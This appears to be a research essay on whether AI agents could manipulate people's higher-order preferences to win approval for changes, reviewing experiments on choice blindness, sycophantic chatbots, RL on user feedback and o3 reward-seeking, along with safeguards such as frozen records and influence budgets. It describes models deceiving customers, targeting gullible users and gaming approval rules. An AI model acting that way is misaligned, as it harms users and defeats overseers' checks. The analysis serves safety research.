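People may not have preferences at every level a designer might add. Ashton and Franklin note that their definition allows arbitrarily high levels, which shows that the levels make sense but not that anyone has preferences at them. The clearest third-order preference in this literature is the wish for consistency that Franklin and colleagues describe, and it would not help in the example. A is consistent with P, and B is consistent with Q, so someone whose only third-order preference is for consistency has no objection to moving from one pair to the other.

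X seems a more useful preference, and many people may have something like it, but the rule must also cover people who don't. If it treats the absence of an objection as permission, the agent needs only two shifts, the same number as without the added level. If it treats the absence as a refusal, no system may ever help those people revise their second-order preferences, even in ways they would welcome, which is a form of lock-in.

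The designer could ask people and record their answers, but Kanwal and Tran warn that asking is itself an intervention. They cite decades of research in which people form their preferences on the spot, influenced by wording, question order and whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. In a well-known example, people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive, but not when told the equivalent figure for deaths. Questions about third-order preferences seem especially open to such effects, because most people will never have considered them. "Would you mind if we changed how you feel about your habits?" and "Are you open to rethinking old worries?" could get opposite answers from the same person. If the agent chooses the wording, third-level approval might be the easiest to obtain.

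### Costs that rise with each level

Ashton and Franklin's view that second-order preferences are more stable than first-order ones suggests that adding a level could weaken the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the pattern continues upwards, with the first level taking one step to shift and each higher level taking twice as long as the one below. If all the shifts together take C steps, then in the terms of the five-step example, the agent gains from manipulation when H is more than 3C/2.

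| Levels above the first | Steps spent on shifts (C) | Shortest horizon at which manipulation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 23 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 3,071 |

This does offer real protection. If a step is one message, ten extra levels would deter an agent that plans over a year of use at eight messages a day. A finite number of added steps never removes the incentive altogether, but a designer may not need it to if the system's planning horizon is much shorter than the time manipulation would take.

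The effort needed for the two shifts may not add together. Higher preferences partly govern lower ones, so a person who has come round to Y, and is now willing to let others talk them out of their worries, may drop P after a single remark from a friend. The agent would then have had to produce only one of the two shifts. And if third-order preferences are as faint as the previous objection suggests, the effort needed might fall at that level instead of doubling.

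The designer also has to know how long the horizon is, which is hard because retraining can make a system that seems to look only one step ahead act as if it plans further. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the session, as YouTube did in 2016. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the predictions reflect how that version behaves later in the session, and the next version chooses videos using those predictions. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that an agent planning over the whole session would adopt. Carroll and colleagues caution that real recommenders are messier, with poor predictions, shifting conditions and other steps that filter the results. Still, a company that measures success by whether users remain subscribed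 after a year may unintentionally give its system a one-year horizon.

### A hierarchy without a top

The definition that allows arbitrarily high levels would also allow infinitely many. In an endless hierarchy, every level would be guarded by a higher one, and an agent that had to work from the top down would have nowhere to start. The formula gives the same result, since no finite horizon is greater than 3(k + 1)/2 for every k. So the regress argument fails for a person with infinitely many levels of preference and a rule that consults them all.

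A rule cannot cover every level of preference by checking them one at a time, and the highest level it checks is effectively the top one for the agent. A person might, however, cover every level with a single preference, such as not wanting an app to change what they want at any level, including this one. People may well have preferences like that. But an agent might shift this preference like any other, and the protection it gives depends on when the rule checks it. The preference can rule out its own removal if the rule checks it before the agent acts, but if the rule checks it afterwards, the person may no longer hold it.

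### A level that judges its own change afterwards

A designer could make second-order preferences the top level and have the system ask people, after any shift in those preferences, whether they approve. Changes to the top level would then be judged, so the fourth premise would be false. But as with Kanwal and Tran's endorsement constraint, people would be judging the shift by the preferences the agent had just produced.

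Asking people afterwards to judge how their preferences changed can still help, but in this example it helps at most as much as adding one more level. A person might come to agree that worrying about attention spans is snobbish and still resent the app for working to change their mind. The agent would then have to remove the resentment as well to pass the check. If that takes one more step, the total falls from 9 to 6, as it did when the designer added X. But if the person is content with how they came to hold Q, the total stays at 9.

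The agent would be looking for what Kulveit and Hadshar's essay calls a fixed point, a combination of preferences and second-order preferences in which neither pushes the other to change. They suspect that people have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the essay, replied that this was nothing to fear, because plenty of the fixed points are good and any process said to have only one must be biasing the outcome somewhere. Steiner thought people instead need a way of reasoning that they trust by their own standards. Kulveit answered that he worried less about the number of fixed points than about people ending up in a bad place because they don't understand the process they have set up. He would trust humans who deliberated in a box for thousands of years, but not a series of ever more powerful GPT models that each decided how to train the next.

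Steiner's reply is persuasive for a process with no stake in the outcome. In the example, both A with P and B with Q are stable, but the agent earns three times as much from B with Q. The more fixed points a person has, the more likely one of them suits the agent, and a check that accepts any fixed point will accept that one.

### A limit from outside the person

The fourth premise would also be false if something other than the person's approval limited changes to the top level. Kanwal and Tran's framework includes such a limit. At each step t, it measures the distance Δ(t) between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy that the designer chooses, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The sum of these distances over the whole interaction must not exceed a budget B.

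Because the sum covers every step, a lasting change keeps using up the budget. In the five-step example, each altered preference counts as one unit of distance from what it would have been under inaction. Shifting P to Q and then A to B uses 1 unit after the first step and 2 after each of the other four, 9 in all. With a budget of 10, an agent with a fifty-step horizon can't manipulate the person at the start and collect the gains for the rest of the interaction. Its best plan is to leave them alone for 45 steps and manipulate them in the last five, for a total of 54 instead of 50. The budget doesn't remove the incentive, but the gain no longer grows with the horizon.

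Extra levels are more useful with a budget, because each additional preference the agent shifts uses up some of it. With X in place, the shortest manipulation that benefits the agent takes five steps and uses 12 units, so a budget of 10 rules it out at any horizon. These figures depend on treating all preferences as equally far apart, and Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure distance. The budget also applies equally to changes people want and changes they don't. If Diana's trainer got her to enjoy exercise, as she had hoped it would, that change would use one unit per step, and she could enjoy exercise for only ten of fifty steps.

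## Evidence on whether people's approval of their own changes can be shifted

The regress argument assumes that people's approval can shift and that trained systems pursue their scores. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly while studying something else. Many of their experiments measure approval, but of different things, such as an answer that a person gives a thumbs-up or a system that they trust and keep using. Neither kind of approval shows that the person endorses a change in their own preferences, since Bob could give every video a thumbs-up and still hate how he is changing.

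### How steady people's preferences are when nobody is pushing

Ashton and Franklin cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* for the claim that second-order preferences are steadier than first-order ones, but offer no measurements of their own.

The longest follow-up comes from a project that began in 2023, when 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences about how an AI language model should behave. About 22 months later, in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of them what they had written and asked whether it still represented their preferences. 488 (92 percent) agreed or strongly agreed that it did. Over the same period, the share of the group using language models daily rose from 5 to 32 percent, so their stated preferences seem to have remained stable despite a lot of new experience.

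The way the researchers asked may have encouraged people to agree. Participants read their old answer and then rated the statement "The answer I gave in the previous study still represents my preferences". Agreeing takes one click and makes a person look consistent. Participants could then edit the answer to match their current views, and 248 did. Only 42 people had not agreed with the statement, so at least 206 agreed that the old answer still represented their preferences and then changed it. Some edits only tidied the wording, but others dropped or replaced a rule. The average edit was 121 characters, about the length of a sentence.

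Kirk and colleagues also sorted the preferences in the old and new statements into twenty topics. Only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent of participants. But if someone left the text unchanged, whether because they were content with it or in a hurry, their new statement was the same as the old one, so this comparison has the same weakness. Asking half the participants to write a fresh answer before seeing the old one would have been more informative.

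These answers may also not measure second-order preferences. Wanting a chatbot to be honest is a first-order preference because it is about software, not about one's own preferences. Someone could keep that preference for two years while completely changing their mind about which of their own tastes they are happy with.

Preferences look less steady when people don't know they are answering the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 percent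 of the time, and more often when the considerations were closely balanced.

Some of this is probably noise from tiredness or inattention, but some people also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 153 people in the largest of the four groups gave inconsistent answers and also kept changing how much weight they put on facts such as how many children a patient had.

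These are judgments about strangers, so they aren't second-order preferences either. They do show that an experiment on approval needs a control group, because some people will go from no to yes on their own. They also suggest that a system could get approval by asking repeatedly. Suppose someone who normally refuses a change would say yes 10 percent of the time, and their answers vary independently. A system that asks five times has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one yes. This isn't endorsement manipulation, because no preference has shifted, but the rule in the five-step example would still allow the change.

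### Defending views one never held

Psychologists have tested whether people agree with an answer because they think they gave it earlier, by showing them answers they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, had participants fill in a paper survey of moral opinions, then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. 69 percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments earlier. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

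Their survey covered general moral principles as well as topical dilemmas. This gives some reason to doubt that abstract values could serve as a top level that no agent can shift, though failing to notice a reversed sentence is very different from giving up a value.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues repeated this manipulation during a close Swedish general election between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. They asked people how they planned to vote, surveyed them on issues that divided the coalitions, and secretly altered their answers to favor the opposing side. Participants then explained the altered answers, saw a summary of their overall position and stated their voting intention again. They detected at most 22 percent of the alterations, and some changed their voting intention.

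These effects may last. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 people, that found lasting shifts in attitudes among people who had come to believe something false about their earlier answers and made up reasons to fit. *Depolarizing American voters* makes the more cautious claim that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". It attributes this to people treating their own survey answers as evidence of what they think, and working out their reasons from there.

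The feedback in the American study was also flattering, because it suggested that people were open-minded. According to the paper, the results might have been different if the researchers had called them "wishy-washy". What people call a change may therefore affect whether they approve of it. The agent in the five-step example gets from P to Q in a similar way, by making a worry seem snobbish.

The results are mixed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that they kept some of their original attitude. A designer could therefore record how confident people are when they approve of a change, and treat low confidence as a warning. But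 an agent that needs confident approval would then have a reason to manipulate people's confidence too.

If most people accept a reversed version of their answer minutes after giving it, their agreement with their real answer after 22 months is weak evidence that they haven't changed. Choice blindness also gives reason to doubt Ashton and Franklin's hope that users would correct a recommender's record of their tastes. The supposed fan of 1970s musicals might object, but they might also accept the description and give reasons for loving *Grease*.

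However, the participants weren't approving of a change, because they didn't know anything had changed. They defended the new view because they thought they had always held it. The person in the five-step example, by contrast, knows that the agent wants to change their taste and has to decide whether to allow it.

### How people rate an AI system that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this question because it measures how people judge themselves after talking to an AI system. Its three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. In all four disputes, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that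 either took the person's side or agreed with the forum.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect, on seven-point scales, of the flattering version compared with the critical one.

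| What participants rated | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

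The flattering version raised people's opinion of the answer, the system and their own conduct. In the experiment with labelled replies, people thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their view of their own conduct just as much. Distrusting a system may therefore do little to protect people from its influence on how they see themselves.

Cheng and colleagues' study had no neutral version, so the figures show the gap between flattery and criticism but not how far either one moved people. They say neutral replies were hard to use because participants often read them as agreement.

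Participants' ratings of their own conduct are the closest measure here to endorsement, and a short chat shifted them by about one point out of seven. But they are still judgments about a past action, and nobody asked participants whether they were glad the chat had changed their minds. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that all participants were told at the end of the live-chat experiment which version they had talked to, and that its stance was not a real judgment of them. Asking the question then would have shown whether people approved of the change once they knew how it had come about.

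Ratings from ordinary use fit this pattern, though they are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* analyzes more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The approval rate was also above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions.

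The low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers chose the conversations, since they often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The ratings are therefore not clear evidence that people dislike having their values shifted. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the researchers found no value judgments that had demonstrably been distorted, but they warn against concluding that there were none. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that pushed back.

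### Whether training rewards systems for moving people

The assumption that systems pursue their score has stronger support, although the most relevant experiment used simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, talk to users played by other language models. They trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model was telling customers that failed bookings had gone through, and it was encouraging simulated therapy clients to take drugs or steal if they wanted that encouragement.

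The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy clients susceptible, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these clients and behaved properly with almost everyone else. A company that checked how its chatbot treated the average user could easily miss this. It could just as easily miss endorsement manipulation if only a few people's second-order preferences were easy to shift.

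Another of their simulations is closer to the five-step example. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience that led them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. It was changing what users did early in the conversation to get higher ratings later. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic.

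In any simulation, the experimenters decide how easily the simulated people can be moved. Language models are also poor stand-ins for particular people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and guess which of four chatbots that person had liked best. It was right 32 percent of the time when it held the conversations itself and 40 percent when it read the participant's conversations, compared with 25 percent by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their favourites 69 percent of the time. So the simulated experiment shows what training does when some people are easy to move, but it can't show how many real people are easy to move.

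Real people's ratings produce a milder version of the same effect. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on their participants' preferences from 2023. When the participants returned, they liked the fine-tuned versions better than the original. Another language model judged those versions to be about half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for reply length and other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with an increase of 2.25 points out of 100 in people's ratings.

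A system trained on human preferences need not become steadily more manipulative. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, such as making a moral decision for the user, and generated 32 replies to each. As the preference model chose from more of these replies, the share of disempowering ones among its choices hardly changed. The model performed better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably give higher scores to replies that left decisions to the user.

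These studies show which behaviour training favours, but not whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, which would let it adapt to a new rule without further practice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

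The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
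|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model broke the promise less often in the right-hand column, where the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the model had been following the leadership. Tests of coding style showed a similar trend on average, though its strength varied from test to test.

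A model like the late version of o3 might not need trial and error to discover endorsement manipulation. If it had read that changes to users count in its favour only when users approve, it might look for ways to get their approval. This goes well beyond what Højmark and colleagues tested. Their models did what they believed the grader wanted, but none of them could change what the grader wanted, and the grader was not a person.

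### An experiment that would test it

None of these experiments measures whether an AI system can shift people's approval of a change in their own preferences, and nobody seems to have published one that does. It would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could recruit people who enjoy long documentaries, want to protect their attention span and say they would refuse to let an app give them a taste for short clips. Each person would then spend two weeks with a chatbot that recommends videos, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

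- **Approval needed.** The chatbot earns reward when the person watches clips, but can recommend them only after the person agrees to a change in taste.
- **No approval needed.** The chatbot earns the same reward and can recommend clips from the start.
- **Control.** The chatbot earns nothing from clips and has no reason to promote them.

At the end, everyone would say whether they approve of coming to prefer clips and explain why in their own words, before seeing anything they had written earlier. The control group would show what people say without the chatbot's influence. If approval is higher in the first group than in the other two, the approval rule probably led the chatbot to change people's views about having their preferences changed. If approval rises equally in both groups whose chatbots promote clips, the shift is a side effect of the promotion rather than of the approval rule.

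Keswani and colleagues found that up to 20 percent of people changed their minds unprompted. If the control group does so at that top rate, the experiment would need about 300 people in each of its three groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. The total of about 900 is slightly more than Cheng and colleagues had in each of their experiments.

The researchers should also record how confident people are, and ask them again a month later, when the chatbot is no longer there to encourage them. The researchers should then explain what the chatbot was trying to do and ask once more. Some people will probably withdraw their approval because the chatbot misled them or because they object to how it changed them. Others may still approve, knowing exactly what happened. If they would have refused without the chatbot, and agreed only because it needed their permission,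 they would be the first documented cases of endorsement manipulation.

An ethics board would want any change in participants' tastes to be small and easy to reverse, which is a good reason to study tastes in video clips rather than political or religious views. Even then, if the researchers offered to help participants get their old tastes back, the people the chatbot had influenced most might refuse.

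## Freezing the second-order preferences

If an AI system can shift the second-order preferences used to judge it, a designer might try to freeze them in one of two ways. With a frozen record, the designer writes down the person's second-order preferences at the start and judges every later change by that record. With an influence ban, the designer keeps using the person's current second-order preferences but forbids the agent to change them. If the person changes their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent, perhaps after talking to a friend, the new view counts under an influence ban but not under a frozen record.

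### Judging by a frozen record

In the five-step example, the record contains P, which forbids the change from A to B. Shifting P to Q no longer helps the agent, because the rule doesn't depend on Q. The shift would only use up a step, leaving the agent with 4 points instead of 5. This is true for longer horizons as well. The regress also stops, because the top level is now a document rather than a state of mind. The designer still has to keep the agent away from the document and from the interview that produced it.

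Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate the idea with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot affect that reward. If it must maximise whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the message itself. Similarly, an agent can influence a rule that consults people's current second-order preferences by changing those preferences, but changing them does not alter a frozen record.

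The record protects people less well if the designer penalizes the agent for forbidden changes instead of blocking them. When the rule used current preferences, the agent could avoid any penalty by shifting P first. A record prevents this, so a large enough penalty will deter the agent, but how large depends on the horizon. Suppose the penalty is a single deduction of 10 points. Over H steps, the agent then earns 3(H − 1) − 10 if it changes A to B at once, and H if it does nothing.

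| Horizon (steps) | Change A to B at once and pay the fine | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 50 | 137 | 50 |

When the horizon is seven steps or longer, the agent does better to make the change and take the fine. Over fifty steps, the fine would have to exceed 97 points to make doing nothing the better choice. A penalty of 2 points for every step the person spends with B would remove the incentive to make the change over any horizon, because B would then be worth no more to the agent than A.

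### Holding people to their first answer

Carroll and colleagues examine the first-order counterpart of a frozen record, which they call the initial-reward objective. It scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start, R_θ₀:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t and a_t is the agent's action. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if the system starts interacting with him after someone else has made him a conspiracy theorist, it scores everything as influenced Bob would, so it keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories. If he recovered, the best policy would be to convert him again.

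A record of second-order preferences can also preserve a bad starting point. Suppose the person in the five-step example has just read an article mocking people who worry about their attention span, and holds Q on the day of the interview. The record then allows the change from A to B, and the agent earns 12. If the person returns to P a week later, their objection has no effect, because the rule uses only the recorded preferences. A company that sets the interview date could also choose one that favors it, such as the last day of an advertising campaign. The incentive to shift P would remain, but it would apply before the record is made.

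Carroll and colleagues call it lock-in when an AI system keeps someone "unnaturally" at one reward function. They borrow the term from discussions of how advanced AI might fix the values of whole societies in place, and apply it to one person using one system.

Their most concrete case is a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. A human player works alongside a robot, and at first the human cares only about delivering finished soups. Doing a task makes the player enjoy it more, and putting one onion in a pot would move half the weight of their preference from soups to onions. If the robot's score depends on the player's initial preferences, it has a reason to block the player from ever using an onion, even when the onion would help the team.

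A frozen record creates this motive only if the agent gains from the person still holding the recorded preferences. In the five-step example it doesn't, because the record only determines which changes are allowed, and the agent earns the same whether or not the person still holds P. The old answer still applies, but the agent has no reason to stop the person from changing their mind. If the designer instead rewards the agent for keeping the person's tastes as P would have them, a person who starts to doubt P may look for short clips on their own and lower the agent's score. The agent then has a reason to talk them out of their doubts. A designer should therefore use the record to limit what the agent may do, not as a goal for it to pursue.

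Carroll and colleagues doubt that updating the record from time to time would be enough, because a person who is already locked in may repeat the locked-in answer. Once converted, Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories at every January interview. Updating the record also gives an agent that plans past the next interview back its original reason to shift P before then.

### Changing people while serving their old preferences

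An agent that serves someone's initial preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate the life.

The initial-reward objective evaluates every step by ambitious Derek's preferences, so the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him. Once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10. Ten such steps add up to −100 by his preferences at the time, but none of that enters the agent's score. The best policy would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000. His disillusionment is a side effect of giving him what he used to want, and the agent gains nothing from it.

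Derek accepted in advance that poetry might make him unhappy, so his unhappiness alone doesn't prove that the assistant wronged him. It is less clear that he accepted losing the ambition itself.

In another of their examples, the agent changes what someone wants in order to give him what he originally wanted. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The agent can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under Charlie's initial preferences, this scores 0, which is better than the −1 for leaving him alone. Under the preferences he has once he is anxious, the same two units score −5.

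Second-order preferences can produce both problems. Suppose Diana's recorded wish is to become someone who enjoys exercise, and her trainer helps her do so. She then trains so much that she loses touch with her friends, and she starts to wish she enjoyed exercise less. The trainer's work still satisfies her recorded wish, as the poetry satisfied Derek's ambition. And an agent rewarded for protecting people's attention spans might earn the most reward by making them dread short clips. It would then push their second-order preferences well beyond P to satisfy the recorded P.

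### Judging by the person who never met the agent

Armstrong and colleagues add a third instruction to their envelope example. The agent must maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but that tells it nothing about what the message would otherwise have been. If we apply this instruction to second-order preferences, the record changes as the person would have changed without the agent. If a friend would have talked the person out of P in the second step anyway, the agent may change A to B in the third.

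Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if what the agent learns to pursue depends only on facts about the world, and not on its own actions. Their main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the mother and father would give the same advice, asking either one reveals a fact. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. They call such a process riggable.

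They then had a simulated agent learn in a small grid where it could walk to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor", but the rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until the agent asked. The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking. It earned 4.9 by its own reckoning but −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given. A system that needs people's approval could similarly avoid asking anyone likely to refuse, if its rule treats people it hasn't asked as undecided.

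Carroll and colleagues' natural-shifts objective applies the same idea to the DR-MDP. It scores each step by the reward function the person would have had then under the inaction policy. This removes much of the lock-in but doesn't help Derek. Left alone, he would have stayed ambitious, so the objective still favours pushing him into poetry.

Such a standard also requires someone to estimate what the person would have become without the chatbot. This may be easy after a week, but after ten years with a companion chatbot the estimate is largely a guess that nobody can check, and the company that runs the chatbot may be the one making it.

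Another drawback, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is that a designer who wants an uninfluenceable learning process has to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Even the instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". In the five-step example, the person might announce halfway through that they no longer care about their attention span. If the agent obeys, it has a reason to cause such announcements. If it doesn't, the person can't correct it, even when their new view didn't result from manipulation.

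### Barring the agent from changing the person

An influence ban leaves the judgment with the real person. Carroll and colleagues write a strict version of it as a constraint on the agent's policy π:

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

ξ^θ is the course that the person's cognitive states take over time, and π_noop is the inaction policy. Every possible course must be exactly as likely with the agent as without it. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent picks the one with the highest real-time reward, which is safer once it can't influence the person who does the scoring.

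The constraint covers second-order preferences because they are part of the cognitive state, but it also covers beliefs and moods. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is inaction. Diana's trainer, for instance, may not nudge her, because nudging changes how she feels.

A designer could apply the constraint to second-order preferences alone. The agent could then give the person a taste for recorded lectures, which P would welcome, but couldn't turn P into Q. Even this narrower ban is hard to meet exactly. If Diana comes to enjoy exercise, she will probably also become proud of enjoying it, which is a change in her second-order preferences.

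The ban would also prevent some of the best things such systems might do. A woman who despises herself for enjoying rest might turn to a therapy chatbot for help losing that contempt, which is a second-order preference. Under the ban, the chatbot could not reduce her contempt any more than she would have reduced it on her own.

Penalising preference shifts allows more change than freezing preferences does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, define some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise a recommender for moving its users away from them. Their two baselines are no change at all and the "natural" shift, ideally the one users would undergo if they could see all available content and choose freely. Since nobody can observe that shift, they substitute the one that random recommendations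 would produce.

The recommender's score then has three parts: how much users value the chosen items under their current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences that random recommendations would have given them. The researchers tested this on simulated users who were easier to satisfy once they had certain tastes. The table shows the results for recommenders trained to plan ahead.

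| How much users value the items, judged by | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Their current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The gains in the lower two rows aren't surprising, since the researchers trained the penalised recommender on the sum of all three. The first row is more informative because it shows that engagement fell by about 30 percent, a loss the researchers call slight but few companies would accept willingly. However, the penalty applies at every step, so, like the recurring charge in the five-step example, it doesn't fade as the horizon grows.

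The preferences in this experiment assign values to items of content, so they are all first-order. A recommender could keep its score high while making users less critical of their own tastes. To cover second-order preferences, the designer would have to estimate them and find a suitable baseline. Random recommendations at least resemble a service that people might use, but random chatbot replies do not. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty falls on harmless shifts too. Ashton and Franklin object that such a baseline ignores how users want to change, which is a fair criticism of the penalty on tastes. But if the aim is to protect second-order preferences, the designer can't use those same preferences to decide which changes to them are welcome.

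### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran's influence budget is more flexible than a ban, because it allows some change. Besides the limit on the total distance from the baseline, its full form has a cap at each step:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

E_π[θ_t] is the person's average preference state at step t under the agent's policy, and E_π₀[θ_t] is the same average under the baseline policy. The function d measures the distance between them, B is the budget, and δ_max is the cap.

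Kanwal and Tran's cap limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one moment, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. This protects people better than a speed limit would. If each altered preference again counts as one unit, the manipulation in the five-step example leaves the person two units from the baseline. A cap of one unit forbids this at any horizon and still lets the agent make one welcome change, such as the taste for lectures. A speed limit of one unit per step would not stop the manipulation, because the agent makes only one shift at a time.

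But the formula compares averages, and an agent can exploit this. Suppose its attempt to shift P works 30 percent of the time, and it leaves the person alone after a failure. The attempt is worth making because it earns 5.5 on average, while doing nothing earns 5. Three people in ten end up fully manipulated, yet the average distance from the baseline never exceeds 0.6 units, well under the cap. Carroll and colleagues' ban would prevent this because it compares the probabilities of whole courses, not just their averages. A designer could also apply the cap to each person's actual preferences, though those are much harder to measure.

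Kanwal and Tran include second-order preferences in θ, so the budget covers them, and the designer can decide how much they count. If a shift in P used a hundred times as much of the budget as a shift in taste, the budget would allow almost no shift in P but still leave room for shifts in taste. The woman at odds with her enjoyment of rest would then be no better off than under the ban.

Kanwal and Tran admit that a no-intervention baseline fails where people's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction. Suppose a gambler would, if left alone, gamble more each month and mind it less. A system that does nothing uses none of its budget, while one that preserves his wish to stop uses more each month, because his preferences move further from what they would have been without it.

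### Removing the reason to interfere

A designer can try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by changing people, instead of limiting how much it changes them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. The agent's actions can raise its reward through several causal paths, and a path-specific objective leaves out any gain that passes through a delicate part.

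In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so the agent calculates the value of each plan as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then appears useless, and the agent takes the long way.

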